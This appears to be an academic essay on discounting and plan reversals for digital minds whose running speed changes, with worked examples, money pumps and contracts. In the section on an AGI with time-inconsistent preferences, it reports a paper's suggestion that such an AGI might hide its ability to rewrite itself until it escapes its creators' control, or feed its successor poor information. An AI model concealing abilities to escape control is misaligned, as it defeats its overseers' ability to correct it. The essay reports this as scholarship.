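Suppose a mind running at human speed discounts at 3% per subjective year. On day 0 it is offered either 100 units on day 30 or 110 units on day 40, and it can wait until day 30 to choose. On day 30 its owners move it to hardware that runs it 1,000 times faster.

| When the mind compares the offers | Value of 100 on day 30 | Value of 110 on day 40 | Preferred offer |
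|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, expecting to stay at human speed | 99.75 | 109.64 | 110 |
| Day 0, expecting the faster hardware | 99.75 | 48.26 | 100 |
| Day 30, running at k = 1,000 | 100.00 | 48.38 | 100 |

A naive mind, which assumes its present speed will last, plans on day 0 to wait for the 110 but later takes the 100. A sophisticated mind, which foresees the upgrade, plans from the start to take the 100. The two minds have the same values throughout and differ only in what they expect to happen on day 30. For the sophisticated mind, the later offer is worth 48.4% of the earlier one on both dates, as the rescaling condition requires.

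Slowing down makes a naive mind more patient than it planned to be, whereas speeding up makes it less patient. On day 0, a naive mind at k = 1,000 values the two offers at 8.51 and 4.12, so it plans to take the 100. If its owners then slow it to human speed on day 30, the later offer is worth 109.91 to it, so it decides to wait.

The reversal does not necessarily leave the agent worse off. Since the choice stays open until day 30, the naive mind that speeds up ends with 100 units, just like the sophisticated one. It loses only if it has acted on its forecast. For example, if it had signed a binding contract for the 110 on day 0, then on day 30 it would have something worth 48.38 to it when it could have had 100. It could also lose by trading with somebody who knew about the upgrade.

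### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) separates three properties that economists had often conflated. An agent's preferences are stationary if postponing two rewards by the same amount never changes which one it prefers today. They are time invariant if, on any day, the agent makes the same choice between rewards at given delays from that day. They are time consistent if the agent ranks two rewards with fixed dates the same way every day. Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third.

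When delays are measured in calendar days, the preferences of the sophisticated mind in the example are time consistent, but they are neither stationary nor time invariant. On day 0 the mind prefers 110 in ten days to 100 at once, but it prefers the 100 if both rewards move 30 days into the future, so its preferences are not stationary. On day 30 it refuses a ten-day wait that it would have accepted on day 0, so they are not time invariant. They are time consistent because it never changes its ranking of 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 40. When delays are measured in subjective time, its preferences have all three properties.

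The table compares this mind with others, again with delays in calendar time.

| Agent discounting by its own clock | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, constant speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant rate, speed change it foresees | No | No | Yes |
| Constant rate, speed change it does not foresee | Yes | No | No |
| Hyperbolic, constant speed | No | Yes | No |

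Only a failure in the last column means that an agent reverses its plans. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement, while stationarity has none. Millner and Heal argue in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that time invariance is often a poor requirement for a society's preferences. It also seems a poor requirement for a mind about to change speed. If a ten-day wait lasts ten subjective days this month and 27 subjective years next month, a mind that discounts by subjective time has good reason to choose differently next month.

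Halevy also tested the three properties on economics students in Canada. On the first day, they chose between $100 immediately and another sum, usually larger, a week later. They also chose between $100 in four weeks and another sum a week after that. Four weeks later, they faced the immediate choice again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent. Another 25 gave stationary answers on the first day but different ones four weeks later, which is the naive mind's pattern. Only 12 fitted the pattern of a hyperbolic discounter, and not all of those were biased towards the present. Halevy suggests that some students had run short of cash; their thinking speed had not changed. The experiment still shows the weakness of testing on a single day, which would have made those 25 students, and the naive mind, look consistent.

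### A human clock that slows with age

Many people feel that the years go by faster as they get older. *Age-Induced Acceleration of Time* (Lemoine, 2016) models how this would affect their plans. In the model, the felt length of a calendar year at age s is proportional to 1/s^α. If α = 1, a year at 40 feels half as long as a year at 20. Psychologists have proposed α = 1 and α = 1/2. The model concerns felt duration, but its mathematics also describes a digital mind whose running speed falls with age.

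A naive person in this model assumes that years will always feel as long as they do now. They become more patient with age because the same wait feels shorter. Several studies have found that discount rates fall as people age, though Lemoine also cites one that found the opposite.

Whether a person keeps to a plan depends on how their discount rate for a fixed calendar date changes as that date approaches. Lemoine splits this change into two parts. The time acceleration effect lowers the rate, because the years around that date feel shorter to an older person. The time compression effect raises it for a hyperbolic discounter, who applies a higher rate to the near future than to the distant future. Someone with a constant rate per felt year has only the acceleration effect, so they grow steadily more patient about any fixed date. If they are naive about this change, they will abandon plans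 to take an early reward and wait for a later one.

For a hyperbolic discounter the two effects can cancel. Take α = 1, and suppose the rate at a felt delay τ is C/(1 + τ). At age s, the felt delay until age t is (t − s)/s, and each calendar year feels 1/s units long. The rate per calendar year at age t is then

(1/s) · C/(1 + (t − s)/s) = C/t.

The person's present age s cancels out of the discount rate, so at 20 and at 40 they apply the same rate to the year they turn 60. They therefore keep to their plans despite being both naive and hyperbolic. Lemoine offers this as one explanation for experiments, including Halevy's, in which people whose discount rates varied with delay later kept to their choices. The cancellation is exact only if the discount function matches the change in the clock, but Lemoine shows that some hyperbolic discounters without an exact match are still less inconsistent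 than naive exponential discounters, especially those who discount steeply.

The acceleration effect disappears for people who correctly foresee how short later years will feel, because a given future year has the same felt length for them from every age. These people are consistent only if they discount at a constant rate per felt year, as Theorem 13 also implies. When α = 1, the person in Drouhin's example, who gives age t a weight of s/t, discounts this way.

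### A clock that speeds up

Faster hardware reverses the acceleration effect, and the naive hyperbolic discounter loses the lucky cancellation. Suppose a naive mind runs at speed k, which is rising at a rate k′ per calendar year, and that its discount rate at a subjective delay τ is C/(1 + aτ). It assumes k will stay the same, so on date s the calendar rate it applies to date t is

r = kC/(1 + ak(t − s)).

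As s moves forward, this rate changes by

dr/ds = C(k′ + ak²)/(1 + ak(t − s))².

If k is constant or rising, everything in this expression is positive, so the mind becomes less patient about every fixed date as it approaches. The effects could cancel only if k′ = −ak², which means the mind is slowing down at exactly that rate. For a mind that discounts at a constant rate, a is zero and the expression becomes Ck′.

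Lemoine's two effects now have the same sign for dates less than k/k′ years away. For later dates, the compression effect changes sign, because the rise in speed adds more subjective delay than the passing calendar days remove. The compression effect then partly offsets the acceleration effect but never outweighs it.

Suppose the speed doubles every year from k = 1, so the sign changes at about 1.4 years. The table shows the calendar rate that three such minds apply to rewards in year 10. All three discount the immediate future at 3% per subjective year, and the hyperbolic one has a = 0.1.

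| Year of decision | Running speed | Constant rate, naive | Hyperbolic, naive | Constant rate, foresees its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 3,072% |
| 5 | 32 | 96% | 5.6% | 3,072% |
| 9 | 512 | 1,536% | 29% | 3,072% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,072% | 3,072% | 3,072% |

The mind that foresees its speed applies the same rate in every year, so it has no reason to revise its plans. The naive mind with a constant subjective rate keeps getting evidence that its forecasts are wrong. The hyperbolic mind's rate stays fairly low for nine years and then rises a hundredfold in the last year.

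### Reversals at a constant speed

A hyperbolic discounter will reverse some plans even if its speed never changes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (30). The agent multiplies an immediate reward by 1, a reward one step away by 1/2, and a reward two steps away by 1/3. Before it buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it buys. Exercising is then worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home without exercising.

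This agent can predict that it will skip the exercise and so avoid paying for the membership, but it cannot make its later preferences agree with its present ones. Strotz described two ways to cope with this. The agent can bind itself in advance, as Strotz did by taking a university salary in twelve instalments rather than nine and giving up some interest. Or it can choose the best plan among those it will actually carry out.

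Lattimore and Hutter treat the second strategy as a game between the agent's present and future selves. In their example, the agent gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at the current step and the two after it. It can take a reward of 4 now, which it values at 8. Or it can take 1 now and then choose between a quicker route that pays 3 at the next step and a slower route that pays 1 at the next step and 3 at the one after. Including the 1 taken now, it values the slower route at 9 and the quicker one at 5. But at the next step its weights for the two remaining steps will be 3 and 1, and it will prefer the quicker route by 9 to 6. If it foresees this, it should take the 4, because it values that at 8 and the quicker route at only 5.

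Such games can have several solutions, depending on what each self expects later selves to do. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, found this in a model of economic growth in which no government can bind its successors. A range of long-run levels of capital was possible because the governments could not coordinate their expectations.

### Mistaking steps for days

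An agent that discounts by wall-clock time should make the same choices however fast it runs. It may still reverse its plans if it has no calendar and tells the time by counting its own steps, as several language models did when token counts and timestamps conflicted. Suppose such an agent discounts rewards at 3% per calendar year and learned at human speed how many steps make up a day. On day 0, it plans to pass up 100 on day 30 and wait for 110 on day 40. On day 30, an upgrade makes it run 1,000 times faster, so its step count reaches day 40 in a little over 14 minutes. It may then conclude that the 110 is overdue and will never come. Or it may count the ten-day wait as 27 years and take the 100.

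In the second case, the wall-clock discounter behaves just like a naive mind that discounts by subjective time. But once it learns from a clock that the wait is really ten calendar days, it goes back to choosing the 110, while the subjective discounter still takes the 100 despite already knowing the date.

### Finding out one's speed by chance

An agent can change its choice without reversing its plan. Suppose the mind at human speed knows on day 0 that it has a 10% chance of getting the faster hardware on day 30. Its best plan is to take the 100 if the upgrade arrives and the 110 if it doesn't. If the upgrade arrives and the mind takes the 100, it has followed its plan. Drouhin leaves uncertainty out of the model because rational people also revise their choices when they get new information.

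The mind should also be willing to give up as much as about 5 units to postpone the decision. By its day-0 values, deciding on day 30 is worth 108.65 on average, compared with 103.50 for committing to the 110 and 99.75 for committing to the 100. The naive mind would give up nothing to wait, because it assigns the upgrade zero probability.

An agent that forecasts well can still reverse its plans if it never finds out how fast it runs. Consider a mind that has always run at a constant speed and correctly gives equal chances to speeds of 1 and 1,000. It discounts at 3% per subjective year, averages over the two speeds, and must choose between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 40. On day 0, it values the 100 at 54.13 and the 110 at 56.88, so it plans to wait. On day 30, with no new evidence, it values the 110 at 79.15 and takes the 100.

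The mind reverses its plan because on day 0, both rewards are more than 80 subjective years away if it is fast. They are then worth so little that its choice depends almost entirely on the possibility that it is slow. By day 30, the rewards are close under either possibility, so the chance of being fast gets its full weight. The reversal would not happen if the 3% were a risk of death instead of impatience. Surviving to day 30 would then be strong evidence of running slowly, so the mind would raise the probability of being slow from 50% to 92% and still prefer to wait. Impatience does not affect whether the mind survives, so its presence on day 30 is no evidence about its speed.

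### How much inconsistency can cost

In the worst case, an inconsistent agent never collects any reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe a game in which an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. Their agent considers only the current step and the next, and weights them equally. At the first step it plans to collect 2/3 at the second, but when it gets there it prefers to wait for 3/4. It keeps postponing in this way forever. An agent that discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.9 per step stops at the third step and collects 3/4.

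An agent that knows its own horizon is short can avoid the trap. If it expects to stop at the second step, it waits once and collects 2/3. Stopping at the first step is also a solution of the game between its present and future selves, but a worse one. Many game-playing programs have the same flaw because they search a fixed number of moves ahead. It seems rarely to do serious harm, presumably because few games keep rewarding delay in this way.

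Small inconsistencies can do only limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter measure the distance between two sets of weights by adding up the differences at every future date. Their continuity theorem limits how much less the agent gets than the best plan would have given it, judged by its original weights. With rewards of at most 1 per step, this loss is at most the distance between the first and last sets of weights, plus the distances between each set and the next, plus an arbitrarily small allowance for the far future. Rounding errors in an exponential discounter's weights therefore do little harm.

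The theorem gives a rough idea of how accurately a mind needs to forecast its speed. Suppose a mind discounting at 3% expects to run at k = 1 but soon speeds up to 1.01 and stays there. If it could earn at most one unit a year forever, its future would be worth at most 1/0.03 = 33.3 units. After rescaling the weights to agree at the moment of the change, the distance between the old and new weights is at most 33.3 − 33.3/1.01, or 0.33. The mind can lose at most twice this distance, which is 0.66 units, or 2% of the largest possible total. If it speeds up to k = 1,000 instead, the same calculation gives a limit of about 67 units. That is twice the largest possible total, so the theorem doesn't rule out any loss.

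Small errors can still accumulate. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a case in which the agent's weights shift by the same small amount at every step and the total loss comes close to the limit. The agent keeps putting off a steady stream of rewards to get slightly better ones a step later. A mind that speeds up a little with every hardware update, and each time assumes that update was the last, has no guarantee that its losses will stay small.

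## Can others profit from an agent whose speed changes?

The naive mind that planned to wait for day 40 lost nothing when its hardware sped up, because it could still take the 100 on day 30. But it can lose if it has already traded on its forecast that its speed won't change. Suppose that on day 0 it holds a claim to 100 units on day 30, and a trader offers to swap this for a claim to 110 on day 40, for a fee of 1. The mind runs at human speed and expects to stay there, so it values the two claims at 99.75 and 109.64 and accepts the swap. On day 30 it runs 1,000 times faster and values the new claim at only 48.38, so it sells when the trader offers 60. After the fee, it has 59 units, when it would have had 100 on the same day if it had refused both offers.

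This is a money pump, which economists also call a Dutch book. Each trade is acceptable to the agent at the time, but the series is certain to leave it worse off. The trader collects 100 on the old claim and 1 in fees, pays out 60 and keeps 41.

That profit is free of risk only if the trader knows the upgrade is coming. Without an upgrade, the mind would keep its new claim, and the trader would have to pay 110 after taking in 101. At these prices, the scheme is profitable on average if the chance of an upgrade is above 18%. A trader who gets better prices hardly needs to know whether the upgrade is coming. The mind would pay up to 9.88 for the first swap and accept anything over 48.38 for the second. At those limits, the trader gains 61.50 if the upgrade comes and loses 0.12 if it doesn't.

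Others can also profit from an unexpected slowdown. A mind at k = 1,000 that expects to stay fast values 110 units due on day 40 at 4.12 and 50 units due on day 30 at 4.25, so it will trade the first claim for the second. If its owners slow it to human speed on day 30, it will pay 100 units to get the first claim back. It then has its original claim again but has lost 50 units.

A mind that discounts by the wall clock and knows the date is safe from both schemes. On day 30, it values the later claim at 109.91 regardless of its speed.

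### The mistake behind the loss

In the first scheme, the mind gains from the second trade, getting 60 for something worth 48.38 to it. Its whole loss comes from the first trade, where it gave up 99.75 for a claim worth 48.26 at the speed the mind was actually going to run. A mind with the same values that foresaw the upgrade would refuse that trade. It also wouldn't need to bind itself, because on day 30 it would still agree with what it wanted on day 0.

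An agent can also misjudge its later preferences when its speed stays the same. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives an example with three days of consumption. On each day, the agent gives that day full weight and every later day half weight. On day 1 it therefore weights days 2 and 3 equally, and it wrongly expects to still do so on day 2.

The agent starts with 3, 2 and 1 units for the three days. A trader with no competitors offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead, which the agent likes just as much because the last two days are now equal. When day 2 arrives, the agent wants more that day than on day 3, and the trader swaps the remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. The agent ends up consuming 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, less each day than it started with, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit out of the original six.

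If the agent foresees the second trade, the best the trader can do is leave the agent with 3, 2 and 1. Laibson's sophisticated agent still disagrees with its later self, so it might pay for a way to bind that later self.

### Protection from competing traders

A mistaken belief does not have to cost anything. Laibson imagines someone who thinks eating an apple will save their life. They would pay ten million dollars for one, but they only have to pay the market price. If they think only one farm's apples will save them, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them far more.

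The mind with the claim to 110 is in the same position. If money earns 3% a year and other traders can bid on day 30, they will push the price up to about 109.91. The mind then finishes with 108.91, more than it would have had without trading, because the first trader sold the later claim too cheaply. If traders also competed on day 0, nobody would make that mistake. The mind would exchange its 100 for a claim to about 100.08 on day 40, sell that claim back on day 30 and end up with its original 100. In Laibson's example, competition likewise returns the agent to 3, 2 and 1 after two trades.

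Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved the general result that in a competitive economy, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The theorem covers time-separable preferences, which add up a separate value for each date. It applies to the minds discussed here because they add up discounted rewards date by date. It might not apply to a mind whose enjoyment on day 40 depended on what it had grown used to by day 30. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, point out that consumers whose tastes change are in general open to money pumps, and give other conditions under which markets protect them.

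An earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) also considered the cost of trading. Without trading costs, everyone is immune to money pumps. With them, money pumps are plausible only against agents with wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. For a fast mind, trading costs include the value lost while waiting for another bid, but this loss is bearable. At k = 1,000 and 3% per subjective year, a bid of 109.91 that arrives after a full day is still worth about 101 to the mind. It should turn down the 60 if it expects a competitive bid within a week, even though it would experience that week as about 20 years.

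Even with competition, an agent can make itself worse off by trading. In Laibson's example, the agent with the half weights starts with 2.5 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1.5 for day 3. After trading at fair prices, it has 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six, so nobody has taken anything from it, but by its own preferences on each of the three days, it would have done better not to trade. This happens even if the agent foresees everything, because on day 1 it cannot stop its day-2 self from trading. It cannot happen to a mind that discounts at a constant subjective rate and knows its future speed, because its later selves carry out the plan that its first self thought best.

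### Contracts that hide their price

A lender can avoid competing with later traders by signing up the customer at the start. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models a borrower who repays a loan in two instalments. When signing, the borrower gives both instalments full weight. When the first falls due, the borrower gives the second a lower weight, β, because it is still in the future. A naive borrower overestimates what β will be.

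Lenders respond with a contract that offers two ways to repay. One is cheap but requires early repayment, and the borrower signs expecting to use it. The other postpones much of the debt at a high price, and the lender sets the terms so that the borrower will slightly prefer it when it is time to repay. For example, let β be 1/2, and let an instalment of x reduce the borrower's well-being by 0.1x + 0.45x² units, so that doubling an instalment more than doubles the loss of well-being. The model then gives the following contracts.

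| | Borrower who foresees β | Naive borrower's expectation | What the naive borrower does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 2.00 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| First instalment | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Second instalment | 1.00 | 0 | 2.11 |
| Net benefit when signing | 0.90 | 1.45 | 0.34 |

The naive borrower takes a larger loan because it looks cheap and ends up with less than half the benefit. The figures are the same whether the borrower expects a β of 0.51 or 1, so a tiny overestimate of one's self-control can do as much harm as a large one. Underestimating it does no harm in this model. Competition forces lenders to lend 3.11 for repayments of 3.11, so nobody profits from the borrower's loss.

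Heidhues and Kőszegi see the same pattern in credit cards, which charge no interest if the customer pays the whole bill within about a month, but charge interest on every purchase if they leave even one dollar unpaid. The pattern depends on locking the customer in. If the borrower in the three-period model could refinance elsewhere without a fee, they would never repay more than they expected. But real borrowers may put off refinancing, or refinance into another contract of the same kind.

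Lenders might also keep some of the money. In theory, firms that expect to earn hidden fees compete by making their opening offers more generous. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, explains why firms may limit this generosity. An overly generous offer attracts people who take the bonus and carefully avoid the fees. Firms can therefore remain profitable even in a market that looks competitive.

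A similar contract for a digital mind might let it repay 100 on day 30 or 220 on day 40. At human speed the mind would never choose to postpone, because it would accept a late fee of at most 0.08. At k = 1,000 it postpones, because it discounts the 220 to 96.8. The mind's preferences are time consistent, and Heidhues and Kőszegi found that wrong predictions make no difference to such borrowers in their market, so this only looks like the same trick. If the mind had foreseen the upgrade, it would have wanted the option to postpone, because the fee comes to 2.9% a year over 27 years by its own clock.

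An outside observer would find it hard to tell this mind from an exploited one. Regulators already face this problem with human borrowers. According to *Are High Interest Loans Predatory* (2020), Americans borrowed $35 billion from payday lenders in 2016 and paid $6 billion in interest and fees, and the argument over these loans is mainly about whether the borrowers are acting in their own interest. For a fast mind, the observer would also need to know whether it discounts by subjective or wall-clock time.

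### A trader who sets the speed

The host that runs a mind's hardware would know about an upgrade before the mind did, and could even order one to profit from it. Suppose a mind at human speed owns a claim to 110 on day 40 and can sell it only to its host. On day 30 the host speeds the mind up a thousandfold and offers 49 for the claim. The mind accepts, and the host makes 61.

Foresight doesn't protect the mind. If it saw this coming on day 0, it would pay the host up to 60.76 for a promise to leave its speed alone until day 40. The mind's preferences are consistent, and the host profits from its power over the mind, much as a blackmailer would. The mind's best protection is the right to sell to someone else, or a contract that fixes its speed until the claim falls due. Discounting by the wall clock would also protect it, unless the host also controlled the mind's only source of the date.

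One can separate these kinds of profit by asking what would happen if the agent knew everything the trader knows. The first pump would stop working because the mind would refuse the swap, so its profit came from the trader's better information. The profit from Laibson's naive agent would disappear for the same reason. The host's profit would remain, because it never depended on the agent's ignorance. Profit from inconsistency alone requires an agent that knows its future preferences, disagrees with them and will pay to do something about it.

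### An agent that cannot trust its later self

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) describe such an agent in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine as capable as humans in every domain. They argue that theorists wrongly take for granted that a rational AGI would discount exponentially. The economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the exponential form, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. Almost every other form makes an agent's earlier and later selves disagree. Miller and Yampolskiy would expect an AGI to be time-inconsistent if its preferences emerged unpredictably from its code or came from human brains.

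Their example is a hyperbolic discounter, like the agent with the gym membership. It divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. It values these at 8 and 10 on Monday, but at 16 and 15 on Tuesday. So on Monday it wants to wait for the larger reward, but knows that on Tuesday it won't want to.

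On Monday, this agent would pay up to 2 units to anyone who could prevent it from choosing the 16. If it pays 1, it gets its 30 on Wednesday, which it could have had for free by waiting. The seller needs no private information to make this sale, since both sides know exactly what will happen.

The agent could avoid the fee by rewriting its own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it divide each reward by 1 + t + m, where m is the time since the rewrite. This in effect keeps Monday's weights permanently. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the two rewards are still worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

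They also give six reasons why it might not do this, at least at first. Its creators may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike changing itself. It may have other ways to control its later self, or it may want to hide its ability to rewrite itself until it has escaped its creators' control. An AGI racing to claim resources in an expanding universe might not want to lose even the few nanoseconds the rewrite would take. Finally, m has to be measured on some clock, and under relativity two clocks can measure different times. A copy sent to another star at high speed would come home with a smaller m than the original and might want different things.

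A digital mind can have this last problem without going anywhere. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Monday at human speed, expecting to stay there, and then runs 1,000 times faster. If it counts calendar days, it still chooses to wait when Tuesday comes. If it counts its own days, the delays are now 1,000 times longer, so the divisors on Tuesday are 1,001 and 2,001, and it takes the 16 even though the rewrite fixed how it discounts a given delay.

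The other ways of controlling a later self are less appealing. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI might make its successor less intelligent or feed it poor information, so that it would defer to instructions left by its wiser predecessor. They add that this is dangerous, and that it fails if the successor will face situations too varied to cover with instructions written in advance. Foreseeing the conflict without being able to prevent it may not help either. He and Zhou (2021) cite a case in *Who Are I* in which people who know they are impatient take a reward too early because they expect to give in later, and do worse in the long run than people who are unaware of their impatience.

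### What a money pump proves

Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with a candidate for a university post who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. A dean charges the candidate $20 for each switch, first from full to assistant, then from assistant to associate, and then from associate back to full. The candidate ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

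Gustafsson holds that a money pump shows irrationality only if the agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, the exploiter does not rely on knowledge that the agent lacks, and the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. The pump against the speeding mind does not meet the first two conditions, so it gives no reason to call subjective discounting irrational.

The candidate can use foresight too, and stop at the assistant post. But Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep the full professorship for a fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that as well, the assistant post. The candidate foresees accepting the assistant post if it were offered, and so would take the associate post before it. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up as an associate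 professor, so the candidate pays to keep a post that was free. A mind that discounts at a constant subjective rate and knows its future speed avoids this trap, because it ranks the outcomes in the same order throughout.

The Monday agent is the difficult case. It knows everything and still pays for what it could have had for free, but its preferences change between Monday and Tuesday. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that it is no more irrational than two people who want different things, and note that it meets economists' definition of rationality at every moment. The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended exploitable agents similarly, comparing them to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can each act rationally and still both do worse than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson answers that the players do worse because they have different preferences, whereas the candidate's earlier and later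 selves have the same ones. This is a good objection to defending the candidate, but it doesn't apply to the Monday agent, whose preferences do change.

*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) grants that an agent resolute enough to stick to Monday's plan cannot be exploited, but denies that rationality requires this, arguing that rationality concerns each action as it comes. Levi, in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, rejects the money-pump argument even against circular preferences. Avoiding exploitation also proves little about whether an agent's preferences are rational. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, notes the long-standing objection that an agent can escape the pump and keep its irrational preferences.

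The reply that an agent's preferences simply changed becomes less convincing the more often the agent needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so transformed over time that they have no lasting concerns left. A mind that merely runs faster has not been transformed in that way. Its excuse is that it didn't know an upgrade was coming, and that excuse weakens with each upgrade. A mind caught by its first upgrade has been unlucky or badly informed, but one that has been through nine and still sells its claims on the assumption that there won't be a tenth is ignoring its own history, and a trader can profit from it every time.

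## What would an agent do if it could set its own speed?

In most of the examples so far, a mind's owners or host set its speed. A commenter in the cryonics thread noticed what a mind could do if it controlled its own speed. Someone who discounts by subjective time can give the future more weight by running their upload more slowly, because less subjective time passes before rewards arrive. The commenter therefore recommended adjusting one's subjective time to make the discounted rewards as large as possible.

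### Cowen's savings account

Cowen considered a similar idea in a 2008 blog post about Krugman's paper on interstellar trade. He asked whether someone could leave a penny in a savings account, fly off at close to the speed of light and return as a billionaire, having hardly aged. At 3% interest, a penny takes about 844 years to grow into a billion dollars. A traveller at 99.99993% of the speed of light would age one year in that time.

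A traveller who discounts by time on board can therefore gain by paying for fuel to shorten the wait for savings to grow. Suppose a trip takes a hundred years on Earth but only one on board, and the traveller has savings of 1,000 and discounts at 3% a year. The trip is worth taking even if the fuel costs 948. The remaining 52 grows to 1,044 in the bank, and since only one year passes on board, that is worth 1,014 at departure, more than the original 1,000.

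Cowen suggested that in such a world the real interest rate could not exceed the cost of travelling into the future this way. In the example, spending 948 of the 1,000 on fuel is like losing just under 3% a year for a century. If fuel cost much less than that, people would save and fly more until the interest rate fell or the price of fuel rose. Cowen was unsure whether this reasoning holds for a whole economy. Savings earn interest because somebody borrows and invests them, and if everyone boards a fast ship, only robots are left to do that. In an earlier Marginal Revolution post, *The economics of relativity*, he had wondered whether interest rates would need a term for speed as well as the usual risk premium.

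A digital mind needs no fuel to slow its subjective time. If it runs at k = 0.01 for a century, it experiences one subjective year and pays for less computing than it would at k = 1.

### What slowing down costs

A mind that discounts at 3% per subjective year values a reward of 100 due in one calendar year at almost nothing when k = 1,000, at 97.04 when k = 1 and at 99.70 when k = 0.1. The value approaches 100 as the mind slows towards a complete stop.

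Slowing down might seem to have an obvious price, since the mind gets less done each calendar year. But suppose its own activity is worth u per subjective year and never ends. The discounted total is

∫₀^∞ u exp(−ρτ) dτ = u/ρ,

and k does not appear in it. In calendar terms, the mind produces ku a year but discounts at ρk, so the speed cancels. At 3% the total is 33.3u whether the mind runs at 1,000 or at 0.01. With no outside risk, slowing down costs this mind nothing by its own standard, and even a tiny reward from outside is reason enough to do it.

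Outside risk gives slowness a price. A risk of h per calendar year adds h/k to the discount rate per subjective year, so the total becomes

∫₀^∞ u exp(−[ρ + h/k]τ) dτ = u/(ρ + h/k).

The table uses h = 1% and compares this mind with one that discounts at 3% per calendar year.

| Running speed k | Subjective rule: 100 due in one year, no risk | Subjective rule: own activity, no risk | Subjective rule: own activity, 1% risk | Wall-clock rule: own activity, 1% risk |
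|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.97 | 33.3u | 0.97u | 0.25u |
| 0.1 | 99.70 | 33.3u | 7.7u | 2.5u |
| 1 | 97.04 | 33.3u | 25u | 25u |
| 10 | 74.08 | 33.3u | 32.3u | 250u |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 33.3u | 33.3u | 25,000u |

The subjective discounter wants some speed, because running slowly exposes each subjective year to more danger. But the benefit soon levels off, and going from k = 10 to k = 1,000 adds only about 1.1u to the value of its activity.

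It also doesn't have to keep to one speed. It could slow almost to a stop until an outside reward R arrives and then run at 1,000 for the rest of its life. If the reward is s calendar years away, this plan is worth exp(−hs)(R + 33.3u), compared with about 33.3u for running fast throughout and in effect ignoring the reward. Slowing down is better when

s < ln(1 + R/(33.3u))/h.

The mind would stay almost idle for up to three calendar years to get a reward worth one subjective year of its ordinary activity. It would wait up to 139 calendar years for a reward worth a hundred such subjective years, although it has only a 25% chance of surviving that long.

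### Bills, rivals and the wall-clock discounter

Memory bills are another reason to run faster, because a slower emulation pays for more calendar time per subjective year. If memory costs 0.1u per calendar year, an emulation running at k = 0.1 pays u per subjective year, which is all that its activity in that year is worth. Computing costs don't favor faster speeds if they are proportional to speed, because each subjective year then costs the same at any speed. If the fastest hardware costs more per computation, that is a reason not to run too fast.

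Competition works much like outside risk. Suppose a mind wants to be first to prove a theorem that takes one subjective year of thought, and its rivals find proofs at random, at a constant average rate of one per calendar year. The mind's chance of winning is exp(−1/k), which is 37% at human speed (k = 1), 90% at k = 10 and 99.9% at k = 1,000. At k = 0.1 it is about one in 22,000.

A mind that discounts by the wall clock has reason to want speed even without rivals or dangers. Without risk, its activity is worth ku/δ, so doubling its speed doubles that value, while the outside reward keeps its weight of 0.97. At the table's 1% risk, going from k = 10 to k = 1,000 is worth 24,750u to it. It should buy speed as long as another subjective year of activity costs less than u, though errors from the computing itself would eventually limit the gain.

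This difference could help an observer tell which clock a mind uses. A mind that turns down free extra speed while it waits for a reward is probably discounting by subjective time.

### Speeding away from a loss

The subjective discounter's incentive reverses for a loss. A payment of 100 due in a year weighs 97.04 at human speed and almost nothing at k = 1,000, so a mind that expects to pay has an incentive to run fast. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that an agent should postpone a loss while the loss grows more slowly than the discount rate. If the loss always grows more slowly, the agent postpones it forever, as in a runaway debt. Suppose a mind has a subjective discount rate of 3% and a debt that grows at 5% a year. If it runs at human speed, it should repay at once. At k = 2, its calendar rate is 6%, so by the same rule it should never repay.

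Dread can reverse this. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, an agent that dreads a loss also suffers while it waits. Suppose each subjective year of dread is as bad as 6% of the loss. At k = 1, the loss of 100 and a year of dread together weigh about 103. At k = 1,000, the agent dreads the loss for a thousand subjective years, and the total approaches 200. This agent would slow down to shorten its subjective wait for the payment.

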